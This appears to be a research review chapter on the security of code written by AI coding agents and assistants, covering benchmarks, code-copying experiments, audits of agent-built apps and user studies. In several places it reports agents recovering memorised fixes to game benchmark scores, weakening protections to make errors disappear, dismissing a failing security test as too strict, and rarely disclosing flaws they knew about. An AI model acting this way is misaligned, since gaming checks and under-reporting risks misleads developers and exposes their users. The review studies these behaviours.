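Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent wrote working code for 57.0% of the SusVibes tasks, the highest share among twelve combinations of agent and model. Its code was both working and secure for only 11.8% of the tasks, so 79.3% of its working solutions were vulnerable. No combination produced working and secure code for more than 12.9% of the tasks.

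Zhao and colleagues tried two ways of helping this agent. In the first, the agent chose the relevant kinds of flaw from a list before writing any code. It picked about seven kinds per task and still often missed the right one. In the second, the prompt named the kind of flaw that the task tested. The share of secure solutions rose to 14.5% with the first method and 15.1% with the second, a gain of five or six tasks out of 186, while the share of working solutions fell to 50.0% and 55.4%.

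The baseline prompt already included a general security reminder, so these results don't show that reminders are useless. Naming the kind of flaw is also a weaker hint in a large project than in a short exercise. An agent that knows to look for information leaks in Django still has to notice that one path through the login code runs too fast.

Newer models do better, though not by as much as their functional scores suggest. The *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, from the security company Endor Labs, covers 21 combinations of coding tool and model on an earlier set of 200 SusVibes tasks. Cursor with GPT-5.5 has the best security score, with 24.0% of its solutions both working and secure. Overall, 84.9% of its solutions work, so about 72% of the working solutions are vulnerable.

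Some of the higher scores depended on memory. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, reports that the security score for Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's agent Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5% after Endor Labs corrected scoring errors and accounted for agents that had recovered an existing fix. In 137 of the 182 confirmed cases of such cheating across all combinations of model and agent, the model remembered the fix from training. The evidence was often hard to explain any other way, such as long comments that matched the official fix word for word, or a vulnerability's catalogue number that was not in the prompt. The true number is probably higher, because a model that remembered the idea of a fix but wrote it in its own way would leave no such evidence.

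Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) report the most recent scores in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They turned 150 vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven languages by removing the flawed function, the whole file or a large part of the project. They favoured vulnerabilities with long repairs in large projects and gave the agents no network access. Five of the six agents wrote working code for about 90% of the tasks, but the best of them on security, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%.

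The scores varied greatly with the kind of flaw. Across all six agents, 34.3% of solutions to memory-safety tasks were working and secure, compared with 2.4% for tasks where the risk was that an attacker could make the server fetch an address of the attacker's choice, and 0.7% for tasks where the risk was that the program could reveal information it should withhold. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each defence requires. Checking that data fits into the space reserved for it is part of writing C well, whatever the program is for, but whether a response may include a customer's email address depends on who will read it. These results are what we would expect if the agents relied on recalling familiar patterns, but some of the program-specific rules may not have been written anywhere the agents could look, in which case good reasoning might not have found them either.

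One added sentence asking for secure code helped much more here than the hints did in SusVibes. The models were newer than those in SusVibes, and the original prompt had no security reminder. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of functionality, and two of the other three models in this comparison gained more than 15 points. The two kinds of flaw with the lowest scores still scored near the bottom with the reminder.

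Contamination can lower a security score as well as raise it, because a model may remember vulnerable code. The researchers' security experts read 120 failed attempts, 20 from each agent, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including its vulnerability. A public project usually contains a flaw for some time before anybody repairs it, so a model may have seen both the flawed and the repaired code.

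Agents in this study wrote secure code at least as often when they rebuilt a large part of a project as when they filled in a single function. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a single missing function leads the agent to recreate the original flaw. Their results can't establish this, because the large and small tasks differ in many other ways.

### The same task beside secure or insecure code

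*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the influence of existing code by giving agents the same task in two versions of a repository that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure.

Their more realistic experiment uses 20 known memory-safety flaws in five C and C++ projects, from CyberGym, a benchmark of flaws in real software. For each flaw, the researchers removed the surrounding code and described what that code should do, without mentioning the danger. They then found code elsewhere in the project that does a similar job and prepared two copies of the repository, one where this similar code has the necessary safeguard and one where it doesn't.

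The edits could have created or removed the target flaw by accident, so the researchers ran a known attack on each copy, once with the original flawed code and once with the official repair. In both copies, the attack worked against the flawed code and failed against the repair. Any difference in the agents' results must therefore come from the code they wrote.

One of the tasks is from OpenSC, a set of programs for working with smart cards. The agent must write part of a function that gives a new file on the card its path. The function copies the path of the parent directory and adds a two-byte identifier at the end. Another file, for a different brand of card, already contains a function that does the same. In simplified form, its secure version looks like this:

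```c
path = parent_path;
if (path.len >= MAX_LEN - 2)          /* missing from the insecure version */
    return ERROR;
path.value[path.len++] = id / 256;    /* first byte of the identifier */
path.value[path.len++] = id % 256;    /* second byte */
```

The array `path.value` has room for `MAX_LEN` bytes, and C doesn't stop a program from writing past the end of an array. If the parent's path already fills the array and the check is missing, the two new bytes overwrite whatever follows it in memory. An attacker who can supply an overlong path can use this to crash the program and sometimes to take control of it.

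GPT-5.6 Sol searched the repository in both versions, found the function for the other card and copied its logic. The new code had the check only in the version where that function had it, so the attack failed there and crashed the program in the other version. In the secure case, the agent wrote that it was applying the existing block "verbatim". Its secure solution is therefore no better evidence that it understood attackers than its insecure one.

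Each of five models attempted every task five times in each setting, for 100 attempts per model per setting. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of its attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it wasn't. The drop was between 25 and 49 percentage points for every model and averaged 35.4.

The absolute scores are less informative than the drop. An attempt counted as secure if the project compiled and the known attack didn't trigger the flaw, so code that did the wrong thing or had another vulnerability could pass. The experiment also has no version without similar code, because the tasks depend on the rest of the project. The 35.4 points therefore combine the harm done by bad examples with the help given by good ones, and the experiment can't separate the two.

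In a second experiment, agents wrote 96 web backends in a folder that held either no other applications, as a baseline, or up to five finished ones, which were either all secure or all insecure. The new application didn't depend on the others. Insecure applications in the folder lowered the share of programs that were both working and secure by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

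With 288 programs per agent in each setting, 3.4 points is about ten programs. Any one agent's change could easily be due to chance, although all three agents changed in the expected direction. Sun and colleagues attribute the larger effect in C and C++ to the agents having to study the existing code there. The choice of tasks in the C and C++ study probably contributed too, since every task had a close example to copy.

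When the neighbouring applications had only vulnerabilities that couldn't occur in the new one, the changes were small and went in different directions for different agents, even when the prompt told the agents to follow the existing style. The agents seem to copy particular ways of doing a particular job. This is evidence against the idea that they infer from careless code that nobody on the project cares about security, and become careless in general.

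Instructions changed how much the agents copied from existing code. In the C and C++ tasks, asking them to follow the repository's structure and style widened the gap between results beside secure code and beside insecure code to 39–55 points. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code, or asking generally for secure code, narrowed it to 11–32 points. With the general request, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 100% beside secure code and 68% beside insecure code.

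In the backend experiment, the warning reduced both the harm from insecure neighbouring code and the benefit from secure neighbouring code, compared with the instruction to follow that code's style. An agent that checked each example for vulnerabilities would have kept the benefit, so the warning apparently made the agents rely less on existing code whether or not it was secure.

Since the C and C++ projects are public, the models could have memorized the original code. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the project's original source in half of its attempts, but failed because the researchers had disabled network access. No other agent tried this in more than 3.5% of its attempts. GLM 5.3, the only model whose reasoning the researchers could read, wrote in 64% of its attempts that it was recalling the original code or trying to. Nobody checked whether its recall was correct, partly because it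 was unclear which version it was recalling. Memorization may have affected the scores in both settings, but it can't easily explain the gap between them, because whatever the model had memorized was the same in both.

Sun and colleagues worry that each copied flaw becomes another example for the next agent, making a project's security steadily worse. This is plausible, especially since in the backend experiment, more insecure neighbours did more harm when the prompt asked agents to follow existing style. But they tested only single contributions, and a real project also has people and tools that remove flaws.

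### Vulnerabilities in applications that agents built

Benchmark tasks start from flaws that researchers have chosen. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) instead studied the vulnerabilities that agents leave in practice. They collected 9,041 open-source applications, almost all web applications, in which agents had written at least 90% of the code, and examined 200 that were publicly accessible. AI auditors searched the code, and two of the authors confirmed each vulnerability by hand.

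The study found 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the applications had at least one. Access control flaws, including missing authorisation, accounted for 28.6% of them, injection for 16.8% and faulty login or session checks for 14.8%. The study has no comparable sample of applications written by people, so it can't show that agents do worse.

The researchers also read the code, its history and its comments to work out how each flaw arose. In 55.5% of cases, the agent had broken a security rule that nobody had stated, such as a requirement to check permissions on the server. Another 14.7% came from designs meant for a demonstration, such as one that stored login tokens in the browser with an encoding that anyone can reverse. In 8.4%, the agent had weakened a protection to make an error go away.

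A further 9.3% arose when an agent added a protection in one place but not in others that needed it. In one application, an agent wrote a check for access keys and applied it to new parts of the program, but left eleven older entry points open. The agent's own check was a secure example in the repository, but such an example helps only if the agent applies it wherever it is needed.

Deng and colleagues tested which conditions reduce such flaws by restoring projects to the state before an agent had introduced a vulnerability and requesting the same feature again. They did this for 70 vulnerabilities under eight conditions, three times each, for 1,680 runs in total. The same flaw or a similar one appeared in 25.8% of the runs.

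| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None (GPT-5.6 Terra with a short request) | 25.7% |
| The request says the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| The agent has a file of security instructions | 11.9% |
| The request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| The request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
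| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| The request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The most effective change was telling the agent that the code should be ready for production, without mentioning security or attackers. For unstated security rules, the most common source of flaws in the 200 applications, the rate fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. The agent may have inferred that strangers would use the program, or that a quick demonstration wouldn't do. Either way, it could evidently avoid many of these flaws but didn't do so without the added instruction.

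Detailed technical instructions made the agents' code less secure. The researchers read the agents' records and reported that the agents followed such requests more literally and used less of their own judgement about security. This would explain why a request that sounds more expert can have this effect. The study changed one condition at a time, so it doesn't show whether adding "ready for production" to a detailed request would offset this effect.

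Records of everyday programming allow a rough comparison between coding agents and people. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis on commits by users of coding agents and found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, 0.15 where a person and an agent had shared the work, and 0.12 where a person had written all the code. Part of the difference may come from the type of work, because people choose which jobs to give agents, and a static tool has more to flag in new web pages than in a small correction.

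Pull requests, in which a contributor asks a project to accept a change, provide weaker evidence on security. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified 1,293 security-related requests among more than 33,000 that agents had submitted on GitHub. Many added tests, documentation or better error handling, and only some repaired a vulnerability. Maintainers took longer to handle these requests than the agents' other ones and accepted them less often. Rejection was more strongly associated with complicated changes and long descriptions than with any security topic. The researchers didn't test whether the code was secure, so an accepted change may still contain a flaw that the reviewer missed.

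### Recognising a flaw and writing it anyway

Sun and colleagues asked three of their agents about the vulnerable C and C++ code the agents had written beside insecure examples. In one continuation of the conversation, the researchers told the agent to review its code and asked whether it contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of these reviews. In a separate continuation, the researchers asked the agent why it had written the code that way. In 76.5% of the explanations, the agents said they had followed other code in the project, which had a similar vulnerability.

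The agents seldom reported vulnerabilities in their code without being asked. When its code was vulnerable, Claude Opus 5.5 warned of this in its final message 11.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 5.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did. A developer who relied on these messages would have missed nearly all of the vulnerabilities.

The 69.9% doesn't show how well the agents distinguish secure code from insecure code, because the researchers asked the question only when an agent's code was vulnerable. An agent that reported a missing bounds check in every review would also score well. The researchers accepted only answers that described the right bug, which excludes vague warnings, but they didn't measure how often the agents raise false alarms about secure code. The sample is also small, with at most 60 pieces of code from each agent.

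Asking for a review doesn't always lead to safer code, either. In the replay experiment by Deng and colleagues, telling the agent to review its changes lowered the rate of returning flaws by only 1.9 points. That instruction was part of the original request, so the agent also had a feature to finish, and many of the flaws were missing access rules. The agents in the C and C++ experiment, by contrast, only had to look for bugs, and a missing bounds check is easier to see than a missing access rule.

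Changing the example changed the code the agents wrote, so they were imitating what they found. This supports their explanation of their own code, although an agent may make up a plausible explanation afterwards. It is still unclear whether the agents knew they were imitating the example.

For most of the C and C++ cases, it seems more likely that the agents didn't consider the danger while writing than that they deliberately followed the project's unsafe style. A programmer who knowingly kept an unsafe convention would usually tell somebody, and the agents almost never did. Following the style deliberately would still make sense in some cases, for instance if an agent assumed that the rest of the program prevents overlong paths. The gap was also wider when agents were told to follow the existing style, which shows that they do respond to such preferences.

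In other cases, agents did consider the security risk and went ahead anyway. Deng and colleagues read the records of the 434 runs in which a flaw came back and found that the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk in 90 of them (20.7%). It often added a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the problem. Wu and colleagues report that Kimi K3 sometimes dismissed a security problem that its own tests had uncovered, on the grounds that "the test is too strict".

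Much of the insecure code therefore came from the agent not using knowledge it had. The general request for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 42% to 68% beside insecure examples, even though the request named no flaw and couldn't have taught the model what a bounds check is. That knowledge may still be pattern recall, because writing to an array without checking its length is one of the best-known mistakes in C, and a model can recognise it without working out what an attacker would do.

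If agents fail mainly because they don't think about security, training them to do so should help. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the less secure Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes tasks for which both had written working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan or test for the hidden security risk. The researchers then trained Qwen to identify security requirements before coding and to write security tests, and also trained it on ordinary coding tasks. Its share of solutions that were both working and secure rose by up to 11.5 percentage points on SusVibes tasks with kinds of flaw absent from this training.

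Training on examples of secure solutions alone made Qwen better at writing working code but didn't reliably make the code more secure. The planning and testing exercises seem to have trained it to look for risks in a way that carried over to other flaws. Most of those flaws had probably appeared in its original training data, so the improvement may come from recalling them when they are relevant.

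## Measuring what happens when a developer uses the assistant

In the tests described so far, researchers judged the model's code as written. At work, a developer usually decides what goes into the finished program, and may reject a suggestion, fix it or make it worse. Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, separates two claims that people often confuse. One is that assistants generate insecure code. The other is that developers ship less secure code because they use an assistant, which depends on the developer as well as the model. The 40% that Pearce and colleagues found for Copilot is evidence only about the first claim.

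Whether an assistant writes insecure code and whether using it makes developers' code less secure are separate questions. A careful developer might discard every insecure suggestion. An assistant whose code is vulnerable 30% of the time would also improve the work of a developer whose own code is vulnerable 50% of the time.

### What a test of the second claim needs

To measure an assistant's effect, researchers need a control group that does the same work without one. They should assign the assistant at random, because developers who choose to use one may differ from those who don't. Some experiments put each participant in a single group. Others have each participant solve one task with the assistant and a different task without it, so that each person's skill affects both sets of results. These experiments also vary which task is done with the assistant.

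The task has to make a mistake likely but not inevitable. If nearly everyone leaves the same vulnerability with or without help, the experiment can't detect the assistant's effect on it.

Researchers mostly score the code by reading it. Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, first tried the static analysis tool CodeQL, but it missed every vulnerability in their trial samples, although it worked on its own examples. Reading code takes judgement, and a reader who expects assistants to do harm may judge the assisted programs more harshly, so readers shouldn't know which group a program came from.

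The participants should also rate the security of their own code. A developer who is confident in a program may put it into use without asking a colleague to check it, so an assistant that raises confidence could do harm even if the code stayed the same. These ratings need a control group too, since people may overrate their code even without AI.

### The early disagreement

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) reports the first randomised experiment on this question. Students had two weeks to write a shopping list program in C, with eleven functions to add, remove, swap, print and save items. They worked in an online editor, which for half of them also offered short completions from Codex, the OpenAI model family behind the first version of Copilot. Of the 105 students who signed up, 58 handed in code, 29 from each group. Three of the researchers then spent about 22 hours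 reading the programs together, without knowing which group each came from.

One function had to write an item's description into a string that the caller supplied. A line near the top of the file set the maximum length at 100 characters. One student accepted a completion that used `sprintf`, which writes as many characters as the item's name requires, so a long name overruns the string. The safe choice is `snprintf`, which stops at a given length. The student's version passed the basic tests.

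The main result is that students with the assistant produced severe flaws at a rate "no greater than 10%" above the control group's. The 10% is a margin that the researchers chose, not an estimate of the harm. They followed a convention from medical trials, where researchers may have to show that a new drug's side effects are not worse than the old drug's by more than a tolerable amount. Here, they tested whether the data ruled out an increase of more than 10% in severe flaws per line of code. The data did so for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06). In both cases, the assisted students had fewer severe flaws per line than the control group, by up to 22%.

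Counting flaws per line favours longer code, however, and the assisted students wrote 281 lines on average, against 248 for the others. The assisted students had 2.21 severe flaws per compiling function, slightly more than the others' 2.09. Since the direction of this small difference depends on the measure, the results suggest that the assistant had little effect on the rate of flaws.

A few months later, a preprint by a group at Stanford reached the opposite conclusion. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for a set of short security-related tasks. Chance put 33 of them in a group with a larger Codex model, which they could question in a separate window, and 14 in a control group. The analysis covers five tasks:

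| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string (Python) | 17 of 33 answers insecure | 2 of 14 |
| Sign a message (Python) | 1 of 33 secure | 3 of 14 |
| Open files only from one folder (Python) | 4 of 33 secure | 4 of 14 |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 12 of 33 open to SQL injection | 1 or 3 of 14 |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | No large difference | No large difference |

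The folder task shows how such mistakes came about. One participant asked for a function that opens a file, then added that it must not open anything outside `/safedir`. The assistant's new version checked whether the path begins with `/safedir`, and the participant accepted it. This check still allows path traversal, because `/safedir/../etc/passwd` also begins with `/safedir`. A secure program works out which file the path refers to before checking whether that file is in the permitted folder.

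The headline results are fragile. The control group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for seven percentage points. For the database task, the paper's text puts 7% of the control group's answers (one person) as open to SQL injection, while its table of results gives 21% (three people). The reported p-value of 0.041 is correct for one person, but with three it would be about 0.31. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for participants' background, the difference between the groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). When they analysed each task separately with the same adjustments, encryption came closest to significance but also missed the stricter threshold that applies when researchers run several tests at once. The evidence still points towards harm on most of these tasks, but less firmly than the abstract suggests.

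Asare and colleagues had 25 participants, nearly all of them students, each write two programs in C, one with Copilot and one without. One program signed users in and the other carried out transactions listed in a file. Each program was scored on the percentage of possible vulnerabilities it avoided. The median score for the sign-in program was 81.8% both with and without Copilot. For the harder transaction program, it was 54.2% with Copilot and 41.7% without, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.36). Of the 17 people whose programs both worked, eight scored higher with Copilot and nine without. To explain the gap on the harder program, the researchers suggest that people who struggle with a hard problem stop thinking about security, while Copilot's suggestions stay as secure as before.

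### Why the results differed

The kind of task seems a more likely reason for the conflict than the choice of tool. Asare and colleagues think the tool is the main reason, but all three tools ran on versions of Codex. Most of Perry and colleagues' tasks depend on one decision, such as which cipher to use, so a single bad suggestion can make the whole answer insecure. A linked list in C involves dozens of small decisions about memory, and the students got many of them wrong on their own. Sandoval notes that when both groups make so many mistakes, a difference between them can be hidden, and that the result might reverse for web backends.

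The programming languages used also fit this account. Both experiments that found no harm used C, as did the only task on which Perry and colleagues found no large difference.

The working conditions also differed. Sandoval and colleagues' students had two weeks and saw completions of at most 64 tokens, roughly 250 characters. Perry and colleagues' participants had about twenty minutes per task and could copy a complete answer from another window. The short time and the complete answers would both make it easier to accept a whole insecure solution without much thought. No experiment has varied the task, the time and the interface separately, so how much each contributed is a matter of judgement.

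### A larger experiment with Gemini

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, recruited freelance developers to write the kind of program that Sandoval had in mind, part of a Python website where users register, log in and keep a list of links. One group was not allowed to use AI, another could use the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third could use the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security but didn't reveal that the study was about AI, because a participant in a trial run had quit after learning that AI was not allowed.

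After removing 30 people who had broken the rules on AI use, the researchers had 53 in each group. They scored only the 138 programs that worked, giving one point for each of five vulnerabilities that a program avoided. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The difference between paid Gemini and no AI had p = 0.025 before correction for comparing three groups and p = 0.065 after, so the paper reports no significant difference.

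Leaving out programs that didn't work may have affected the comparison. It removed 12 people from the free group but only three from the paid one, and those removed may well have written less secure code than the rest.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of flaw:

| Share of working programs with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
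| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

In cross-site request forgery (CWE-352), someone logged in to the site visits a hostile page, which makes their browser send the site a request to delete a link. The browser attaches the user's login automatically, so the site treats the request as genuine. A common defence is to include in each form a secret value that other sites can't read.

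Gemini helped most where there is a well-known standard defence, such as a password hashing function or a placeholder in an SQL command. It made little difference to request forgery, where the code that handles a deletion looks complete and the danger comes from another website. This is consistent with pattern recall, but the developers without AI had the same strengths and weaknesses. Nineteen participants said they had taken steps against SQL injection, and only four against request forgery. The developers may never have asked Gemini about request forgery, in which case the result reflects gaps in their knowledge as much as the model's limitations.

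### What a null result can exclude

"No significant difference" can mean that an assistant does nothing or that the experiment was too small to tell. Jost and colleagues planned for this by calculating in advance how many people they needed. The calculation uses an effect size called *f*:

```
f  =  standard deviation of the group averages
      ÷ standard deviation of the scores within a group
```

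They chose a sample of 159 people, which gives an 80% chance of a significant result if the true *f* is 0.25. Scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 1.04 points, so an *f* of 0.25 would correspond, for example, to true averages of 1.80, 2.12 and 2.44. The study therefore had a good chance of detecting a gain of 0.64 points out of five from the paid version, if the free version gave half that gain.

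The actual analysis had 138 people, which lowers the chance to about 74%. The researchers also observed a smaller effect than they had planned for, with an *f* of about 0.18. If that were the true effect, an experiment of this size would detect it a little less than half the time. (These figures are approximate because the final analysis used a different statistical model from the planning.) The null result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit as large as the one they observed.

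Confidence intervals are more informative here. Converted into points, the paper's estimates give a range from a loss of 0.15 to a gain of 0.8 for the free version, and from a gain of 0.07 to a gain of 1.0 for the paid version. Correcting for several comparisons would widen both ranges somewhat. The experiment is fairly good evidence that Gemini didn't make these developers' code much less secure, but it leaves open whether Gemini helped a lot or hardly at all.

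This matters for the paper's main conclusion, that programming experience improves security and Gemini can't fully replace it. The paper gives two figures for how much one more standard deviation of experience, about five years, multiplies the odds of avoiding a vulnerability. The text reports 1.43, but the table of estimates has 1.23 and another sentence in the text agrees with the table, so 1.23 is the safer figure. It amounts to about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The same table puts the effect of paid Gemini at 1.54, or about half a point.

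So the estimated benefit of the paid version is about twice that of five years' experience, although it is less certain. Only the effect of experience was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that experience matters more than Gemini. The statistical model had no term for testing whether experience makes less difference among people who use an assistant, so it can't show whether an assistant can substitute for experience. Experienced developers may still get more out of Gemini. Several said they checked its output against what they knew.

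### More working programs, none of them secure

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, studied code whose purpose is security. They had 44 professional developers each write two pieces of Java code, one with Copilot and one without, and told them that both correctness and security would count. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

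The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. Everyone managed it, in 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without. The harder task was to write a program that counts the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox using OAuth, a protocol that lets a program access someone's account without learning the password. 10 of 22 developers (45%) got it to work without Copilot, compared with 20 of 22 (91%) with it, who took little more than a third of the time.

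None of the 88 programs was fully secure. For the encrypted connection, 19 of the 22 developers without Copilot and 18 of the 22 with it allowed outdated versions of the encryption protocol. Nobody in either group checked that the server's certificate carried the right name. A certificate is a signed statement of who a server is, and a program that doesn't check the name will accept an attacker's valid certificate for a different site.

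The OAuth programs all lacked two standard protections, `state` and PKCE. `state` is a random value that ties Google's response to the request that prompted it, so that an attacker can't substitute a different response. PKCE proves that the program collecting the access token is the one that asked for it. Every program also left the client secret, which identifies the application to Google, in its code or in an unencrypted file. This is hard to avoid in a desktop program, because the secret has to be on every computer that runs it.

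No program was fully secure, so the share of fully secure programs can't show whether Copilot helps. Comparing individual mistakes between the groups can, but most mistakes appeared either in every program in both groups or in few programs in either. The paper's two examples of OAuth code, one written with Copilot and one without, have almost the same structure and omit the same protections. Perhaps both follow the same published sample, which a developer can find with a search engine and a model can learn in training.

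Developers with Copilot wrote twenty OAuth programs that worked but were insecure, compared with ten from developers without it, even though the study found no significant effect on security. A program that doesn't run can't expose anyone's inbox, so an assistant that improves only functionality can increase the amount of vulnerable software in use while the vulnerability rate stays the same.

Mousavi and colleagues also tested whether the developers could have gotten more secure code by asking for it. They reopened 38 of the Copilot conversations and added the request "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices." For the encrypted connection, Copilot then fixed 13 of the 14 programs that allowed outdated protocols and the only one that accepted every certificate. It added the missing name check in 42% of cases, and in nearly half of the rest it recommended the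 check without writing it.

Asking for a security review helped much less with OAuth. Copilot advised against keeping secrets in files but didn't move the ones developers had already put there. For access tokens on disk, it suggested hidden files or stricter file permissions, which don't stop an attacker who gains control of the machine. It never mentioned `state` or PKCE. The advice was sensible, so a developer might reasonably have concluded that nothing important was missing.

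### Developers rarely ask for security

Few developers made such a request on their own. Only seven of Mousavi and colleagues' 44 participants mentioned security to Copilot, although the participants knew it would count. Five of the seven had copied a sentence from the task description, and the other two raised security deliberately. One of those two asked for a review of a working OAuth program and received useful recommendations but did not carry them out.

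Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, found the same habit with a coding agent. They interviewed 15 software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them use Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, on a task of their choice. According to the paper's main account of the results, none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, even though they had just discussed it in the interview. A later passage says 12 of the 14 left it out, so the exact number is uncertain, but most participants left it out by either count.

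One task called for a web address where users update their profiles by sending a user number, a new display name and a short biography. In one session the agent trusted the user number in the request, so the code lacked an authorisation check, as in the message board example. The request format that the task prescribed makes this mistake easy to make. The engineer saw the flaw at once. Another engineer, on a different task, asked the agent whether any security concerns remained and learned of a way to overload the server. The other 12 engineers didn't catch any security problem that the task hadn't mentioned.

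Interviews can explain the behaviour that experiments measure. The engineers in this study described security as something to check when reviewing the agent's code, where it competes with deadlines, and one admitted, "I become lazy with AI tools." Bappy and colleagues conclude that assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. But developers also left security out before assistants existed, and the study had no control group, so it can't show that these engineers would have thought about security earlier if they had written the code themselves.

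*The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of an AI assistant from the effect of a security reminder by comparing four groups on a task that involves storing users' passwords. Participants received an assistant, an instruction to make the storage secure, both, or neither. If the assistant applied good practice by default, the group with only the assistant should do about as well as the group with both. The researchers observed 21 students in a laboratory and ran an online experiment with 80 freelancers. The assistant alone wasn't enough. According to the abstract, many participants let it write the security-related code and put convenience first, but explicit instructions led them to secure results.

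This agrees with the tests of agents in the previous section, where a general request for secure code sometimes helped considerably. But in most of the experiments with developers, participants didn't mention security to the assistant even though their own instructions mentioned it.

Bad advice from an assistant can also lead developers to write insecure code. To study this, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, gave freelancers a version of ChatGPT manipulated to recommend insecure password storage. Because the researchers controlled the advice, differences in the results came from the developers and from the warnings or guidelines they saw. According to a summary by Bappy and colleagues, developers often accepted outdated methods such as MD5 (a way of scrambling passwords that attackers can undo quickly),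 and security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code. The experiment measures how well people resist bad advice, but not how often a real assistant gives it.

### Overconfidence with and without an assistant

This research is best known for finding that assistants make developers overconfident. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure than the control group rated theirs on every task, although the assisted answers were usually less secure. Among people whose encryption was insecure, the average rating of their own answer's security was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. Within the assisted group, people with insecure answers on the folder task rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0, while those with secure answers rated it at 1.5.

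The later experiments support only half of this finding. Developers do overrate the security of their code, but they seem to do so with or without an assistant. In Jost and colleagues' study, the average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. All three groups thought their programs were rather secure but had left most of the five vulnerabilities in them. Mousavi and colleagues asked participants whether they had solved each task securely. Developers recognised that they hadn't for eight of the 44 programs written without Copilot and three of the 44 written with it. That difference is in the same direction as Perry and colleagues' result, but it isn't statistically significant.

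An assistant may thus make already overconfident developers slightly more confident that their code is secure. Part of the reason could be that the assistant produces working code. Developers can see whether their program runs, but a missing certificate check has no visible effect until an attacker exploits it.

Developers also vary in how readily they accept the assistant's code. Asare and colleagues' participants accepted about 84% of Copilot's suggestions and edited roughly a fifth of those. Perry and colleagues' participants copied far less, and those with security experience were more careful on some tasks. On the database task, participants with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's answers, compared with 25% for those without it. In Jost and colleagues' study, though, people who reported some security experience had slightly lower scores than those who reported none, a difference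 that could be chance.

### Which assistants these experiments cover

| Experiment | Participants | Assistant | Programs | Security with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex, as completions | Linked list in C | About the same |
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Codex, in a separate window | Five short tasks, three languages | Worse on four tasks |
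| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly students | Copilot on Codex | Two programs in C | No significant difference |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 freelancers | Gemini, free and paid | Website in Python | Higher scores, not significant |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot on GPT-4o | Two tasks in Java | No significant difference |

The experiments published in 2026 used older assistants. None of the five gave developers a current coding agent that reads a whole project, runs its own tests and changes many files at once. Bappy and colleagues watched engineers use an agent, but it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, and they had no control group. A controlled experiment with a current agent may exist, but newer work still relies on the older experiments. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), a November study of 400 AI-generated web applications,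 takes its premise about developers from Perry and colleagues, whose participants used a model from 2022.

The old results could overstate or understate the security risk of using agents. Newer models write secure code more often, which should help the assisted group. But developers who delegate a whole feature read less of the code than those who accept it line by line, so they have fewer chances to catch flaws. Agents seldom report flaws unasked. Control groups are also becoming harder to recruit. Jost and colleagues had to exclude seven people who used AI when they weren't supposed to, and 34 of the 47 people in the final group without AI said they would have liked to use it.

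### Little evidence about the model's own reasoning

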